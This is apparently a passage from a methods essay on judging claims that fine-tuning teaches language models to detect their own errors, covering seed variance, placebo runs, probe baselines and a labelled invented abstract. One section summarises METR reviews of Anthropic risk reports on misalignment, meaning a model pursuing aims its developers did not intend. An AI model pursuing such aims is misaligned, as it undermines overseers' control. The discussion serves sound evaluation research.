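A claim about a training method covers all the models it could have produced with different random seeds, the numbers that fix random choices such as the initial weights of a LoRA add-on. One training run samples only one of those models, and adding test questions just makes that model's score more precise.

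If AUROC varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.03, and the choice of test questions adds a standard error of 0.017, a single run has a total standard error of √(0.03² + 0.017²) ≈ 0.034. Using ten times as many questions would lower this only to 0.030, while averaging eight runs on the original questions would lower it to 0.020.

Salas repeated the planning experiment with eight new training seeds, keeping the same 24 training plans, recipe and 80 test problems. Salas evaluated each tuned model three times alongside a fresh run of the untuned model. The tuned models solved between 45 and 70 problems, and the untuned model solved 1 every time.

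The significance test treats each seed as one observation. If training had no effect, each seed's difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative, so all 2⁸ = 256 sign patterns would be equally likely. All eight differences have the same sign in only two of those patterns, so p = 2/256 ≈ 0.008. With five seeds, the smallest possible p-value is 2/32 ≈ 0.06, so this test needs at least six paired runs to get below 0.05.

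The 0.008 accounts only for random variation between training runs. All eight runs used the same 24 training plans, so a different set of 24 might have produced a different gain.

Another comparison in the same paper shows how a single run can mislead. Salas compared a model trained on plans that the checking program had accepted with one trained on plans that Qwen itself had picked. The first solved 102 of 160 problems and the second solved 69. A test that treated the problems as independent gave a p-value of about two in a million. Salas then trained eight new pairs. Each model gave 480 answers, and the differences in successes were +67, +21, +40, −33, +29, −66, +7 and +59. The seed-level test gave p = 0.37.

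Pooling the answers would have hidden that the result changed sign between training runs. The models trained on accepted plans solved 39.0% of 3,840 problems and the others 35.8%. An ordinary test that treated all those answers as independent would give a p-value of about 0.003.

Papers on error signals should therefore pair a real run with a placebo run for each seed, with the same data order, and calculate the difference d between their scores. For n seeds, the 95% interval is

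mean(d) ± t × SD(d)/√n

where t comes from the t-distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. It is 2.36 for eight seeds and 4.30 for three. Three seeds therefore give an interval about three times as wide as eight with the same spread. Two or three seeds can still expose an unstable method, but they are usually too few to establish a small gain.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

Not every paper needs all eight baselines, because authors who claim less need to rule out less.

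| Claim | Minimum baselines | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The tuned model performs better | Same readout on the starting checkpoint; common answers, or risk compared at equal coverage; several training runs | The tuned model wins by more than the variation between runs |
| Training improved the representation | All of the above, plus the same frozen probe with the same labels on both models; text-only and untrained-network controls | The probe does better on the tuned model, by more than the controls can explain |
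| Training created the signal | All of the above, plus the base model; probes at several layers, including one with a hidden layer; placebo runs; questions unlike the training set | Probes on the earlier models are close to the text-only control, and only real labels produce a gain that carries over to new topics |

If a product announcement says only that the new model flags its errors more reliably, the baselines in the top row are enough. A paper that uses a phrase such as "learns to know what it knows" makes the claim in the bottom row. Even if the paper passes the baselines there, its claim holds only for the kinds of probe tested, since a more powerful probe might have found the signal earlier.

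### An invented abstract

Suppose a reviewer receives a paper with this abstract:

> We present a fine-tuning method that gives language models the ability to detect their own errors. After training on 5,000 graded answers, a chat model's AUROC rises from 0.58 to 0.81 on held-out trivia questions, and its calibration error falls from 24% to 5%. We conclude that self-knowledge can be taught.

The "before" score comes from a stated percentage, and the "after" score from the probability that the model answers "yes" when asked whether its answer is right. The reviewer asks for the missing baselines. All the results below, except the two published scores, use the starting checkpoint's answers.

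| Measurement | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Published "before" score | 0.58 |
| Starting checkpoint, yes-or-no readout | 0.66 |
| Text-only classifier | 0.70 |
| Placebo runs, labels shuffled within topic (mean of eight) | 0.74 |
| Frozen probe on the base model | 0.75 |
| Frozen probe on the starting checkpoint | 0.76 |
| Frozen probe on the tuned model | 0.77 |
| Tuned model, yes-or-no readout (mean of eight) | 0.79 |
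| Published "after" score, one run on its own answers | 0.81 |

The published gain is 0.23. Changing the readout accounts for 0.08 of it, because the starting checkpoint scores 0.66 when asked the same yes-or-no question. The placebo runs add another 0.08, presumably from practice with the format and from learning which topics are hard. Correct labels add 0.05. The last 0.02 comes from using a better-than-average run and scoring it on its own answers.

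The eight paired differences between real and placebo runs are 0.06, 0.03, 0.07, 0.04, 0.05, 0.02, 0.08 and 0.05. Their mean is 0.05 and their standard deviation is 0.02, which gives an interval from 0.033 to 0.067. Correct labels therefore helped, but they account for only about a fifth of the headline gain.

Training did not create the signal, since frozen probes already reach 0.75 on the base model and 0.76 on the starting checkpoint. There is also little evidence that training improved the representation, because the probe gains only 0.01 after tuning. But the tuned model clearly performs better for users who can only ask it questions. Temperature scaling, fitted on the same 5,000 answers, cuts the calibration error from 24% to 7%, so almost all of the improvement in calibration was available without fine-tuning. On medical questions, which were not in the training set, the tuned model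 scores 0.70 and the placebo 0.69.

An abstract that fits these numbers would be:

> Fine-tuning on 5,000 graded answers makes a chat model's reports about its own correctness more informative. On held-out trivia, AUROC rises from 0.66 to 0.79 (mean of eight runs). A probe on the untuned model reaches 0.76, so most of the information was there before our training. Training on correct labels gives an AUROC 0.05 higher than training on shuffled ones (95% interval 0.03 to 0.07), but the benefit does not extend to medical questions. Temperature scaling achieves most of the improvement in calibration.

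This describes a useful method for getting a model to report what it already represents. The result is probably also more publishable than it looks, since few papers can identify where their gain came from.

### Existing checklists

Some researchers have proposed standards for parts of this list. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) has a checklist for studies that add a learned vector to a model's activations. Under this checklist, researchers should apply the vector to tasks on which the model already scores at least 95% and confirm that accuracy doesn't collapse. They should also plot the labels the model produces before and after, to check whether the vector simply forces one answer. If accuracy on the easy tasks collapses, they should describe the effect as a label bias rather than a repair of the model's reasoning.

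Both checks suit models fine-tuned for error detection. A model that has learned to flag answers indiscriminately will catch many of its errors, but it will also flag answers to questions it almost always gets right. A histogram of verdicts would quickly reveal a model like the vulnerability detector that learned to label nearly everything safe.

The checklist also includes the cosine similarity between the steering vector and the directions that directly raise the probability of each label. A high similarity suggests that the vector works by making a label word more likely. The same check is worth running whenever authors attribute a trained confidence report to a direction inside the network.

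### Closed models

Outsiders who study a commercial model usually can't see its activations or get its base version, so they can't run a frozen probe. They can still compare stated confidence with repeated sampling and with a text-only classifier. If the developer offers fine-tuning as a service, they can also train on shuffled labels and repeat the training several times. Steyvers and colleagues' study of GPT-4.1-mini could have included a shuffled-label run.

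An outsider using these methods can show that the tuned model performs better and that the correct labels made a difference. They can't show that training created the signal, because the untuned model's activations could contain it even if every available readout scores poorly. But if repeated sampling from the untuned model detects errors as well as the tuned model does, the signal was there before training.

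Developers can run every baseline on the list themselves and publish the scores without releasing the weights. A table of AUROCs for the base model, the starting checkpoint and the tuned model would be a big improvement on current practice, since Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the recent release reports they reviewed.

Outside evaluators with privileged access face the same attribution problem in safety work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the dangers from the company's own models, with separate claims about what the models can do covertly, whether training has given them hidden harmful tendencies, and whether safeguards would prevent harm. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section on misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section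 in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but credited this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training.

The distinction matters because if the models are safe due to their training, the next generation might be safe too, but if they are safe because they can't yet do much damage, they will become less safe as they improve. An error signal has the same problem on a smaller scale, since a good score doesn't show whether the signal will still work on a different topic or after another round of training.

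Jurkovic and colleagues also set out the conditions of their review. They based it only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions during Anthropic's review of the text. METR had better access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and list the kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

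An outside evaluator of an error signal in a closed system should state what access it had, who could block or edit the report, and which conclusions depend on evidence that readers can't see. An evaluator can also agree with a developer's conclusion without finding its evidence adequate. In May, METR (2026) wrote that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion of very low risk from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research. In a March review of a separate Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) based its confidence partly on weeks of public use without a major incident, which is evidence about the outcome but only weak evidence about its cause.

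### Cost, and whether users should care

Eight real runs and eight placebo runs are feasible for the light fine-tuning typical of this field. Authors will object to the added compute, since many papers now have only one run. But each of Salas's runs took 72 training steps on a single graphics processor, and the LoRA add-on in the AIME study trained in five minutes.

The objection is much stronger for long reinforcement learning runs on large models. Authors could run the repeats and placebos on a smaller model from the same family, train the large one once, and limit their claims about causes to the small model. They could also make weaker claims. But a tight budget doesn't justify skipping baselines that need no training. In the invented paper, one such baseline, asking the starting checkpoint the same yes-or-no question, removed about a third of the headline gain.

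Another objection is that users need only a signal that works, wherever it came from. For many purposes this is right. Someone who reads a chatbot's stated confidence benefits from a more accurate one even if the base model already had the information, and a company that has properly compared its tuned chatbot with the old one doesn't need a placebo run.

The origin of a gain also determines whether there was a simpler way to get it. Fine-tuning can have side effects that temperature scaling and frozen probes can't, because they leave the model's answers unchanged. When Jin and colleagues trained their method on general data, it reduced Mistral's calibration error more than temperature scaling did, but the model's accuracy on the multiple-choice questions fell from 59.8% to 51.6%. The Llama model's average on five general benchmarks fell from 72.8% to 67.0%. A user with access to answer probabilities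 and some labelled questions of the right kind might prefer temperature scaling, which fits only one number.

Users also rarely ask only the kinds of question used to test the model. A clinic that bought the invented model for its AUROC of 0.81 would get 0.70 on medical questions, and could not have learned this from the original abstract.
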